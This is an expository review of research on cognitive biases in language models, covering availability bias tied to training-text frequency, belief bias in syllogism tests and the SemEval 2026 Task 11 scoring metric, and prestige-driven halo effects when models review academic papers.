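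Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses near the top and put its warnings in long lists. A yes-or-no count may also hide large differences in repetition. Wikipedia may name both a use and a danger once, while the rest of the web repeats the use thousands of times. If so, text frequency could still be the explanation, but the Wikipedia measure would be too crude to show it.

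A harder version of the test suggests that many of these errors come from missing knowledge rather than availability bias. The wrong options were diseases closely related to the right one, and models could also answer that they did not have enough information, which is a sensible response when they lack the knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B chose that option on 51% of the contraindication questions and 22% of the questions about uses. For IBM's Granite-3.1-8B, the figures were 67% and 13%. Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo-2-7B usually guessed wrongly instead, but wrong guesses are evidence of availability bias only if they lean towards the more common disease, and accuracy scores don't show whether they do.

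The skew might still affect advice in a way that resembles availability bias. If a model has learned many of a drug's benefits but few of its dangers, its overall assessment could be too favourable, even if each statement is true. Multiple-choice questions about single facts don't test for this.

### Giving the model the missing text

If the problem is missing knowledge, supplying the text should help. Developers do this through retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *RPDR* (2026) uses retrieval for questions about rarely mentioned subjects because models often fail to memorise facts about these subjects or confuse them with more popular ones.

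In the drug study, retrieved passages from Wikipedia and PubMed helped when they contained the answer. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, passages that named the disease raised accuracy by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses, so these models could use a written warning at least as well as a written benefit. Passages that did not mention the disease lowered accuracy by 8.9 and 11.3 points respectively, because the models declined to answer more often.

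A search through skewed text returns skewed passages, so Rayeed and colleagues tried retrieving passages for the safety questions from the official labels instead. On the 135 contraindication questions for which the label named the condition, accuracy rose from 40.0% with ordinary prose to 55.8% with a passage from the label. On the other 211, it fell by 4.9 points. Over all 346 questions, accuracy improved by only about 3 points.

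Some of those 211 failures may reflect how PrimeKG records diseases. For example, it might list adult-onset myasthenia gravis where the label lists only myasthenia gravis. Either way, it is worth checking whether the retrieved text contains the answer and sending each question to the source most likely to have it. On questions about uses, labels that did not name the disease lowered accuracy by 11 points compared with ordinary prose.

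Retrieval does not entirely remove the influence of the training corpus. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy generally rose with the frequency of the answer in the corpus, even when the model had supporting text in its prompt. Models may pick familiar answers out of a passage more easily, which would fit the theory that familiar outputs start out more probable. But more common answers may also belong to easier questions, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

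### Wrong answers that are also commoner ones

To find availability bias itself, researchers have to look at which wrong answers models give. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, did this with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They asked it for simple functions, such as one that squares its inputs and then adds them, and then for the same steps in reverse order, adding the inputs and then squaring the sum. They expected the first order to be more common in code because programmers use it to calculate distances and variances.

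Reversing the order in 12 combinations of operations lowered Codex's accuracy from 50% to 17%. When the reversal led to an error, 75% of the programs solved the original, supposedly more common problem instead. Asked to square a sum, Codex once correctly named its function "square_sum" but squared the numbers before adding them. Availability bias predicts this kind of error, but Jones and Steinhardt conjectured which order was more common and did not count how often each occurred.

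Later research calls a more general version of this error "knowledge overshadowing". Suppose many texts say that the singer Maria Lund was born in Oslo, and one says that a chemist with the same name was born in Bergen. If a user asks where the chemist was born and the model answers Oslo, the more common fact has overshadowed the rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines this formally. Two sets of statements share some words, but each set has its own distinguishing words and correct continuation. Overshadowing happens when the prompt contains the rarer set's distinguishing words but the model gives the more common set's continuation.

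This definition separates overshadowing from simple ignorance, since the model gives a specific wrong answer that belongs to a more common case. It also suggests a test, described in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The test is to delete the word "chemist" from the prompt and see whether the model's probabilities change. If they barely change, the word had almost no effect on the answer. The paper uses this test to predict errors, then counteracts the influence of the more common condition while the model generates its answer.

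#### Small digits

Numbers allow a cleaner comparison because digits are easy to count. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers in many real datasets that start with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that numbers in the OLMo-2 training corpus follow this pattern closely.

They then wrote seven sets of arithmetic problems in which every digit appears equally often in the correct answers. A model with no preference would use each digit about 10% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, often used 1 more than 12% of the time and used 8 and 9 too rarely. When it got an answer wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small, and the distribution of these digits came close to Benford's law. This second result is better evidence of availability bias because it shows the direction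 of the errors. Outside the test, though, an unsure model could reasonably guess a small first digit.

The link to the corpus is less certain. Shao and colleagues counted digits in one corpus, but most of the models they tested were trained on other corpora. They do not claim to have shown that the skew in the text caused the errors, and they say that doing so would require controlled changes to training. The practical damage also seems small. When they switched off the few artificial neurons most strongly associated with the digit 1, the models used that digit less, but accuracy on the four reported kinds of problem changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

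#### Famous countries

The best evidence linking counts to biased choices comes from Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but the OLMo-2 corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the country mentioned more often will get this wrong.

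OLMo-2's developers released copies of the models saved at many points during training, so Chan and colleagues could compare each copy's choices with the text it had been trained on by then. They tried to predict the choices from which name had appeared more often in that text, which came first in the question, and which was the correct answer. Near the start of training, frequency was usually the best predictor. After the 32-billion-parameter model had been trained on 9 billion tokens (the pieces into which models divide text), frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

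Larger countries also tend to get more mentions, so a preference for common names could reflect partial knowledge of the right answer. Half the versions of the task address this by asking for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong. Frequency was still the best predictor in eight of those nine versions.

The preference did not last. The model next tended to choose a name by its position in the question. On the question about countries' areas, it began to use the actual areas after about 400 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model took about a trillion tokens to do the same, and the two smaller ones never did. So on this task, large models seem to rely on familiarity early in training and mostly stop later.

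Chan and colleagues also trained much smaller models from scratch. Even late in training, these models were more accurate when the correct answer was the more common name. The early preference for common names was much weaker when the natural text mentioned every country about equally often. This is causal evidence for small models, although evening out the mentions also changed which texts the models were trained on. The evidence for the large models is still correlational.

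#### Two accounts of the same fact

Current models rarely fail outright on the kind of factual question that earlier models got wrong, but they may still give only one side when sources disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which published sources conflict. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others give August 27. They tested whether 32 models could recall both accounts without documents to consult.

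The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, only one on 45.3%, and no correct account on 2.4%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar results. Letting models reason first often helped, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points. But sometimes a model concluded while reasoning that one account was the consensus, and left out the other.

Pan and colleagues then counted the documents that supported each account, using web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. When more documents supported the more common account, models failed completely less often but gave one-sided answers more often. When more documents supported the rarer account, models gave complete answers more often, with an increase of one standard deviation corresponding to a rise of 15 percentage points. Frequency therefore seems to affect both whether a model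 has learned a fact at all and whether it recalls the less common version.

This is close to availability bias, but the evidence is indirect. An answer counts as one-sided whichever account it gives, so the scores do not directly show that models chose the more common one. Pan and colleagues infer that they did because one-sided answers were generally more frequent when the document counts were more unequal. The documents also stand in for training corpora that developers have mostly not disclosed. Giving only one of two published dates is an omission, a milder fault than naming the wrong country.

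### Familiar words and fixed verdicts

Frequency might also affect how readily a model changes its answer. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, using model judges, which are language models that developers use to grade text. They asked 13 judges whether users' requests were safe, then added an explanation of an unfamiliar word or event in each request and recorded whether the verdict changed.

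Alloula and colleagues estimated how familiar each request was by counting words in FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and scoring the request by its rarest word. Judges changed their verdicts less often when the rarest word was fairly common. Verdicts changed about twice as often in a set of 194 requests built around slang and events from after July 2024 as in a second set with mostly older references. The explanations also improved the judges' average score on the newer set by about 10%, but gave no consistent benefit on the second.

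An unbiased judge would show the same correlation, because an explanation gives no reason to change the verdict on a request the judge already interprets correctly. Demonstrating a bias would require requests for which the explanation should change the verdict, but the judge keeps its first one because the words are familiar.

Common words with new meanings come closest to such a test, and the results are mixed. One request concerned people online telling others to "learn Chinese", slang aimed at athletes who are playing badly. No judge changed its verdict after reading the explanation, though the request seems harmless with either meaning. For another request, which used a basketball star's name as slang, 38% of the verdicts changed. Alloula and colleagues conclude that word frequency is an imperfect measure of what a judge knows.

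Alloula and colleagues found clearer rigidity when they changed the definition of "unsafe". On one set of requests, the new definitions should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges altered only about 5%. The judges followed the changes more than twice as well when the same rules sorted requests into categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety. They could evidently apply the new rules, but the safety framing made them less likely to do so. Alloula and colleagues think this resistance probably comes from safety training after pretraining, in which case rebalancing the training corpus would do little to fix it.

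## Reasoning tests in which logic and belief conflict

To measure belief bias, researchers give models the kind of test that Evans, Barston and Pollard gave people. The test includes valid and invalid arguments for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Counts of text are little help in measuring this bias, because it is in how a model judges an argument, whatever facts the model has learned.

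### Four kinds of argument

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each kind:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
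| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The two valid arguments have the same form, and so do the two invalid ones. Needing oxygen doesn't prove that mice are insects, and needing water doesn't prove that roses are flowers. A model that accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about mice must be responding to something other than the form.

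Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgment a content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure it with a score based on A, the model's accuracy on each kind of argument:

content effect score = ½ × [(A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable))]

Each difference is the accuracy a model gains when belief supports the right answer. A score of 0 means believability has no effect, and 1 means it determines every verdict.

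Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote 1,280 syllogisms about related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and set aside 30% for testing. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60.92% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, it correctly judged 98.04% of those with unbelievable conclusions and 67.50% of those with believable ones. The gaps of 39.08 and 30.54 points average 34.81 points, or a score of 0.348. The same formula gives 0.47 for Evans and colleagues' human subjects, who judged different arguments.

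A general preference for one answer does not affect the score. A model that always answers "invalid" gets every valid argument wrong and every invalid one right, whatever the conclusion, so both gaps are zero. Random guessing also scores about zero, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

### The first results

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that language models have this bias. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024 as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. The researchers wrote new problems so that models could not have memorised the answers, then gave the problems to both people and models.

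One example starts from the premises that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. People often accept the conclusion that some students write essays. When the second premise is instead that some people who read are professors, they are much less likely to accept that some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid because the readers who write essays or are professors may not be students.

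People and all five models, which included DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. As in the 1983 experiments, people and three of the models were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable.

Belief had no detectable effect on accuracy in an easier task. Lampinen and colleagues asked people and models to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. Both groups usually gave the logical answer, even when it was absurd. This fits McCoy and colleagues' analysis, in which models favor familiar outputs mainly when they are uncertain of the right one.

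People and models also tended to fail on the same syllogisms, even among arguments of the same kind. Models may have learned this pattern from human writing, or some arguments may be harder for any reasoner. The researchers did not vary the models' training, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### What written reasoning changes

Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models both ways, with sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and found significantly lower content effect scores with written reasoning. They report these results for two of the models:

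| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.67% | 97.33% | 95.31% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.92% | 93.10% | 60.92% | 92.50% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.50% | 86.64% | 90.83% | 99.10% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.04% | 100% | 97.06% | 99.90% |
| Content effect score | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

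The last score should probably be 0.018, which is what the printed accuracies give, but it is close to zero either way.

The single score hides a difference between the models and people. When Qwen3-14B answered directly, believability changed its accuracy by 36 points on valid arguments and only 6 points on invalid ones. Its problem was almost entirely that it rejected valid arguments with false conclusions. Believability affected Evans and colleagues' human subjects more on invalid arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that valid arguments with false conclusions are rare in training text. That would explain the model's pattern, but these results don't test it.

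Written reasoning removed most of the bias without changing the models, so both could already judge most of these arguments correctly. It probably helps because working through the form of an argument makes a model more certain of the logic, which reduces the influence of belief on its answer. Qwen2.5-32B still showed some bias on invalid arguments, wrongly accepting about 13% of those with believable conclusions and none of the others.

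Models can also use reasoning to justify the believable answer. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write apparently logical steps but treat an obvious fact, such as that birds aren't cows, as a reason to call an argument invalid. According to the paper, this happens consistently when logic and belief conflict. A reader who shares the belief may find the reasoning convincing and miss the error.

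### When a preference for one answer looks like belief bias

Poddar and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 14 in all, on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree, minus accuracy when they conflict. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 46.9 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had gaps of about 1 point. Two models had negative gaps, meaning they were more accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

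These figures overstate the bias in some models because Poddar and colleagues counted every conclusion with nonsense words as unbelievable, even though nobody has prior beliefs about such words. They started with 40 ordinary syllogisms and made a second version of each with invented words, such as "All blargs are zimons". They then reversed the order of the premises in all 80.

Their published totals imply these numbers of arguments:

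| | Believable | Counted as unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A program that answers "invalid" every time would show a "belief bias" of 52 points, even though it ignores the content of the arguments. Logic and belief agree on the 18 valid, believable arguments and the 64 invalid, unbelievable ones, and the program gets 64 of those 82 right, or 78%. They conflict on the other 78, of which it gets 20 right, or 26%. On the 80 ordinary arguments alone, which divide almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and believability, the gap would be only 5 points.

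Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like this program. It accepted only 16% of valid arguments and, judging by its published precision, about 2% of invalid ones. If it had done so regardless of the conclusion, it would still have had a gap of 43 points. The same rough calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Measured gap | Gap expected from its preference for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | +43 |
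| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +12.5 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −25 |

Gemma accepts too many arguments of every kind, which makes it appear to have a reverse belief bias. Its gap is less negative than this tendency alone would produce, which suggests that it also has some ordinary belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows clearer evidence of belief bias than Llama 3.2 3B, although its measured gap is much smaller.

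A preference for one answer would produce about 7 of the 10.8 points, averaged over all 14 models. The remaining 4 points probably understate the effect of belief, because half the arguments contain nonsense words and can't elicit any belief.

Poddar and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the same verdict on an ordinary argument and its nonsense version, and the results support this reading. Llama 3.2 3B gave matching verdicts 92% of the time, which would be surprising if most of its answers depended on belief. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99% of the time and was also 99.6% accurate, so its consistency does reflect good logic.

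Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by treating nonsense as a third category. They tested reasoning about what is obligatory or permitted, and about what is certain or possible, and found content effects in both. One premise that conflicts with common sense is that you are not obliged to care for your children. It follows that you are permitted not to, however objectionable that sounds. The bias therefore extends beyond arguments about categories of animals to the reasoning people use to apply rules.

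Poddar and colleagues found no benefit from asking models to think step by step, which seems to contradict Bertolazzi and colleagues, but the result is weak evidence against written reasoning as a remedy. Poddar and colleagues' prompt also told the models to respond with exactly one word, so the answers could not include written reasoning. Some of the models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason before answering even without being asked.

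### A competition in twelve languages

The broadest recent comparison comes from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. In 2026, its Task 11 asked teams to build systems that judge syllogisms by their form alone. It had separate contests for English and for a set of 12 languages, each with and without irrelevant premises. The organisers supplied 960 English training examples, and the main English test had 191 syllogisms.

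The organisers' "total content effect" is easy to confuse with Bertolazzi and colleagues' score. Half of the total content effect measures the difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable arguments, and the other half measures the difference between valid and invalid ones. The second half penalises a model's preference for one answer, which may be a fault but isn't belief bias.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) shows how much this matters. It describes a system in which a language model translated each syllogism into formal logic, and Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, tested whether it was valid. Translation errors often broke valid arguments, so this method classified only about half of them correctly, compared with 98% of invalid ones. Believability made little difference to either figure, and Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula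 gives a score of −0.02, but the total content effect was 26.28 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Akinfaderin and Diallo also combined the votes of five setups using Llama 4 and Qwen3 models. The combined system judged 96% of valid arguments correctly, whether or not the conclusion was believable. On invalid arguments, it scored 90.2% with believable conclusions and 91.9% with unbelievable ones. The total content effect was 3.39, but Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives a score of only about 0.01, which indicates almost no belief bias.

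#### A ranking that depends on single answers

SemEval ranked systems by this formula, with accuracy as a percentage and the content effect in percentage points:

ranking score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

A perfect system scores 100, but a single mistake can lower the score sharply. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of a multilingual system made one error in 192, for an accuracy of 99.48%, and received a ranking score of 58. The error lowered accuracy in only one of the four groups, so the formula counted it as a content effect.

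Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large an effect chance alone would produce. Even if a system is equally accurate on all four kinds of argument, its few errors won't divide evenly among them. The formula for the total content effect ignores the sign of each difference, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. For a system with true accuracy a and N arguments of each kind, the expected result is approximately:

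expected content effect = 200 × √[a(1 − a) ÷ (πN)]

The English test had about 48 arguments of each kind. An unbiased system that is 98% accurate should therefore show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, which cuts its ranking score to less than half that of a perfect system. Kartáč and colleagues compared the English entries with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four had a significantly larger content effect.

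In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash without any added logic program. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B further on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real things. Kartáč and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 of the training examples.

| System | Accuracy | Total content effect | Expected from chance |
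|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 98.43% | 2.13 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 12 languages | 96.87% | 4.16 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after further training, English | 96.34% | 2.15 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, English | 84.17% | 14.67 | 3.7 |

Gemini's result in English is about what an unbiased system would get. Muhamad and colleagues conclude that it reasons worse in other languages. This is plausible, but it depends on about six errors in 192 answers. The small Qwen3 model's effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, although some of it may come from a preference for one answer.

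This metric also makes it hard to judge the effect of written reasoning. Akinfaderin and Diallo report that, when the prompt included worked examples, written reasoning raised Llama 4 Maverick's content effect from 3.83 to 10.11 on a set of only 200 syllogisms. An unbiased model with 85% accuracy would average about 5.7 by chance on that many syllogisms, so neither number is strong evidence of bias. Chance may also explain their finding that the best prompt differed between models.

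#### Perfect scores

Several systems scored 100 in the English contest. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model and pattern-matching rules to identify the form of each argument, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Muhamad and colleagues used Gemini to rewrite the arguments in a standard form, then judged them with fixed rules. Once a program has the correct form, the believability of the argument's content can't affect the verdict.

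Shaikh and colleagues instead trained small language models on thousands of artificial syllogisms, including some with meaningless symbols. Every version scored 100 in English, even without the methods added to reduce bias. On the multilingual test with irrelevant premises, accuracy fell to 89.06%. So a small model can learn to judge plain syllogisms by form, but it may still fail to find the form in messier text.

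A model with low bias can still reason poorly. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model with under a billion parameters on syllogisms in several notations. An especially abstract notation, which removed recognisable content, lowered the content effect from 9.57 to 5.89 but also reduced accuracy from 90% to 59%.

Kartáč and colleagues found that 10 of their system's 21 errors on the 500 examples came from incorrect labels in the training data. The organisers seem to have corrected such mistakes in the test set, but some wording remained ambiguous. For example, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flowers are plants or that some are not. Such ambiguities could change a system's rank, because one wrong answer can lower its score by 42 points.

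### Harder arguments and newer models

Strong models now judge simple syllogisms almost perfectly, so they make few errors that could reveal belief bias. But a bias that disappears on an easy task can return on a harder one, as o1-preview's results on sorting showed. Published syllogism tests don't seem to cover the strongest models of late 2026, so the best evidence about recent models comes from tests of other kinds of reasoning.

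*DERELAB* (2026) tests models on arguments whose conclusions hold by default but can fail when new information arrives. For instance, birds can usually fly, so a particular bird probably can, unless it turns out to be a penguin. It tests for confirmation bias, a tendency to hold on to a belief when new evidence goes against it. Confirmation bias is related to belief bias, but in this test the model has to revise a conclusion instead of judging a fixed argument.

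The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5-mini correctly identified that new evidence weakened a conclusion 95.4% of the time but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time, so it evidently failed to apply evidence it had interpreted correctly. The larger GPT-5.1 had a bias of 0.94 on arguments with exceptions and conflicting sources, and 0.25 on structurally simpler ones. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, as it did on syllogisms.

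Later models vary widely in confirmation bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that can search for information and measured an effect of 42 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but detected none in Claude Opus 5. Since the task involves searching as well as reasoning, these results can't replace a syllogism test. They do suggest that prior beliefs may still distort a model's conclusions even if it scores almost perfectly on simple logic.

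### Whether it is reasonable to trust a believable conclusion

So far, the standard has been logical validity. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad draws on the work of psychologists who study human reasoning to argue for using probability instead. On this Bayesian view, a good argument makes its conclusion probable, and that probability depends partly on how probable the conclusion was beforehand. A believable conclusion is then a legitimate reason to trust an argument, unless the task is strictly logical.

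A standard treatment of "if" in logic allows the inference from "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly" to "If Tweety is a bird and one second old, Tweety can fly." Most people would reject this inference, and they seem right to do so. Most birds can fly, but hardly any one-second-old birds can, so the premise is highly probable and the conclusion is highly improbable.

Thorstad's main case is the Wason selection task. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the rule to test is that any card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule, so the correct choice is to turn over the ace and the seven. Fewer than 10% of people choose those cards, and people often choose the ace and the two instead.

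The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that turning over the two is a sensible way to learn whether aces and twos generally go together, even though it can't disprove the rule. Suppose each appears on one side in 13. If they are unrelated, the chance of finding an ace behind the two is 1 in 13, but if they always go together, it is certain. The seven is less informative, because it would probably have no ace behind it in either case.

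Chinchilla also tended to choose the two, and Thorstad argues that anyone who excuses people on these grounds should excuse the model. The usual objection, that the calculations are too hard for people, has less force for language models because they are built to handle probabilities. Thorstad adds that Chinchilla's answers became more logical after what he calls five rounds of pretraining on the task. He takes this as evidence that the model could follow the logical interpretation but had not been using it.

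The defence is strongest when the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks a model whether an argument is any good may want to know whether to believe its conclusion, and then the answer should take all relevant background knowledge into account. But the defence is much weaker for the syllogism tests, which usually state the logical task. Poddar and colleagues told models that a syllogism is correct "if the conclusion follows from the premises". The prompt in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* is more explicit: "Ignore the meaning, realism, or plausibility of the statements." Models still showed belief bias under both sets of instructions.

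A possible defense is that the models interpreted the instructions correctly but used believability as a clue when they could not determine whether an argument was valid. That would be a sensible guess if most believable conclusions they encounter come from valid arguments. It would explain the error, but the answer would still be wrong because the instructions rule out that clue.

The effect of written reasoning is also hard for the Bayesian account to explain. If Qwen3-14B had interpreted the question as one about probability, its beliefs about the conclusion should still have strongly influenced its answers when it worked more carefully. Instead, that influence almost disappeared. Asking for reasoning may have changed how the model interpreted the question, but a simpler explanation is that it interpreted the question as one about logic all along and answered badly when it didn't work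 through the steps.

Even in ordinary conversation, rejecting an argument because its conclusion is false can lead to the wrong correction. The argument about whales is valid, so its false conclusion shows that a premise must be false, in this case the claim that all mammals walk. If a model tells a user that the conclusion doesn't follow, the user may try to repair the reasoning and go on believing the false premise.

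## The same work under different names: tests of the halo effect

The misleading influence in a test of the halo effect is a name, rather than the content of an argument as in a test of belief bias. Researchers give a model the same paper, essay or application several times, change only a prestige cue such as the author's university, and compare the scores. Nisbett and Wilson needed separate groups of students for their warm and cold films, because someone who had seen one version could not judge the other afresh. Models keep no memory between separate requests, so one model can grade the same text thousands of times under different names. Repetition averages out the randomness in its answers, and any remaining difference must come from the cue.

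It is harder to say whether that difference is a mistake.

### When a name is fair evidence

Suppose 60% of the papers from a famous laboratory are good, compared with 40% of those from an obscure one. A judge reads a paper and notices strengths that are four times as common in good papers as in bad ones. If the paper comes from the famous laboratory, the odds that it is good are 60/40 × 4, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. If it comes from the obscure one, they are 40/60 × 4, or about 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. So a perfectly rational judge rates the same paper 13 points higher under the famous name. As the earlier formula for odds implies, the gap shrinks as the text itself becomes more decisive:

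| Evidence in the text that the paper is good | Famous laboratory | Obscure laboratory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 to 1) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 4 to 1 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| 20 to 1 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| 100 to 1 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 0.8 points |

A gap in scores therefore proves a halo effect only if the judge has information showing that the name is irrelevant, or if the gap remains even when the text contains decisive evidence of its quality. A name can be irrelevant because it is unrelated to the work's quality, or because the task is to grade the text alone.

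Even a model that reasons this way will make a biased judgment if it learned the wrong starting estimates from skewed praise in its training text.

### Audits of peer review

These tests most often use academic reviewing, partly because many journals show reviewers the authors' names. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten papers from the journal PNAS to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They attributed each paper to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. The model acted as an editor and as a specialist reviewer, and graded every combination 50 times. With five questions per trial, this produced 402,500 responses.

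Papers from the less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer, a difference of at most one point on a scale from 1 to 100. The editor's penalty was statistically significant in the physical, biological and social sciences, even after correction for the number of tests.

The result for rejections is much weaker. Affiliation with a less prestigious university raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, with a p-value of 0.045 before correction, and had no detectable effect on the editor's. All ten papers had already passed review at PNAS, so few were close to rejection, and the effect could be larger on weaker papers. A narrower result did survive correction. Women's disadvantage relative to men in reviewers' rejections was 1.6 percentage points greater at the less prestigious universities.

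The study's most striking result is that revealing the author cut the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points. This result deserves less weight than the others because it compares 80,000 reviews of work by named authors with only 500 reviews of anonymous work. The 8.2% rejection rate for anonymous work amounts to 41 rejections, so chance alone could easily move it by a point or more.

Howell and colleagues argue that the quality penalty is a bias because the text was identical, so the affiliation carried no information about its quality. But only the experimenters knew that they had assigned the universities at random. For the model, a Harvard address might have been weak evidence about things the text can't show, such as how carefully someone ran the experiments.

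The differences between fields fit this defence poorly. Howell and colleagues suggest that an institution's standing is more informative in biology, which depends on well-equipped laboratories, than in social science. A judge that used affiliation for this reason should have penalised obscure universities most in biology, but the editor's penalty was 1.1% there and 1.7% in the social sciences. The social science papers may have been harder to judge from their text, which would also lead a rational judge to penalise obscure universities more in that field, but the study doesn't test this.

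#### Small preferences behind tied scores

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked institutions and compared the scores in pairs. They also calculated a "soft" rating from the probability the model gave each possible score. If a model gives 70% probability to a 6 and 30% to a 7, it prints 6, but its soft rating is 6.3.

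All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions. Here are the results for four of them on papers that the conference had accepted:

| Model | Printed score: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins / tie | Soft rating: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% / 67.4% | not available |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% / 67.5% | 49.8% / 29.6% / 20.5% |
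| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 56.8% / 27.7% / 15.5% |

Whole-number scores hide small differences, whatever the training, while a soft rating counts as a win even if it is only 0.01 higher. A win rate of 68.6% therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but gives almost no information about its size. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that later training has masked a preference the models still have, but the results could arise without any such masking.

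To measure the effect on decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for each model, based on the scores it gave papers without author details. QwQ 32B then moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above its threshold when they were attributed to a highly ranked institution and 17.5% when attributed to a lower-ranked one, a difference of about five papers in 126.

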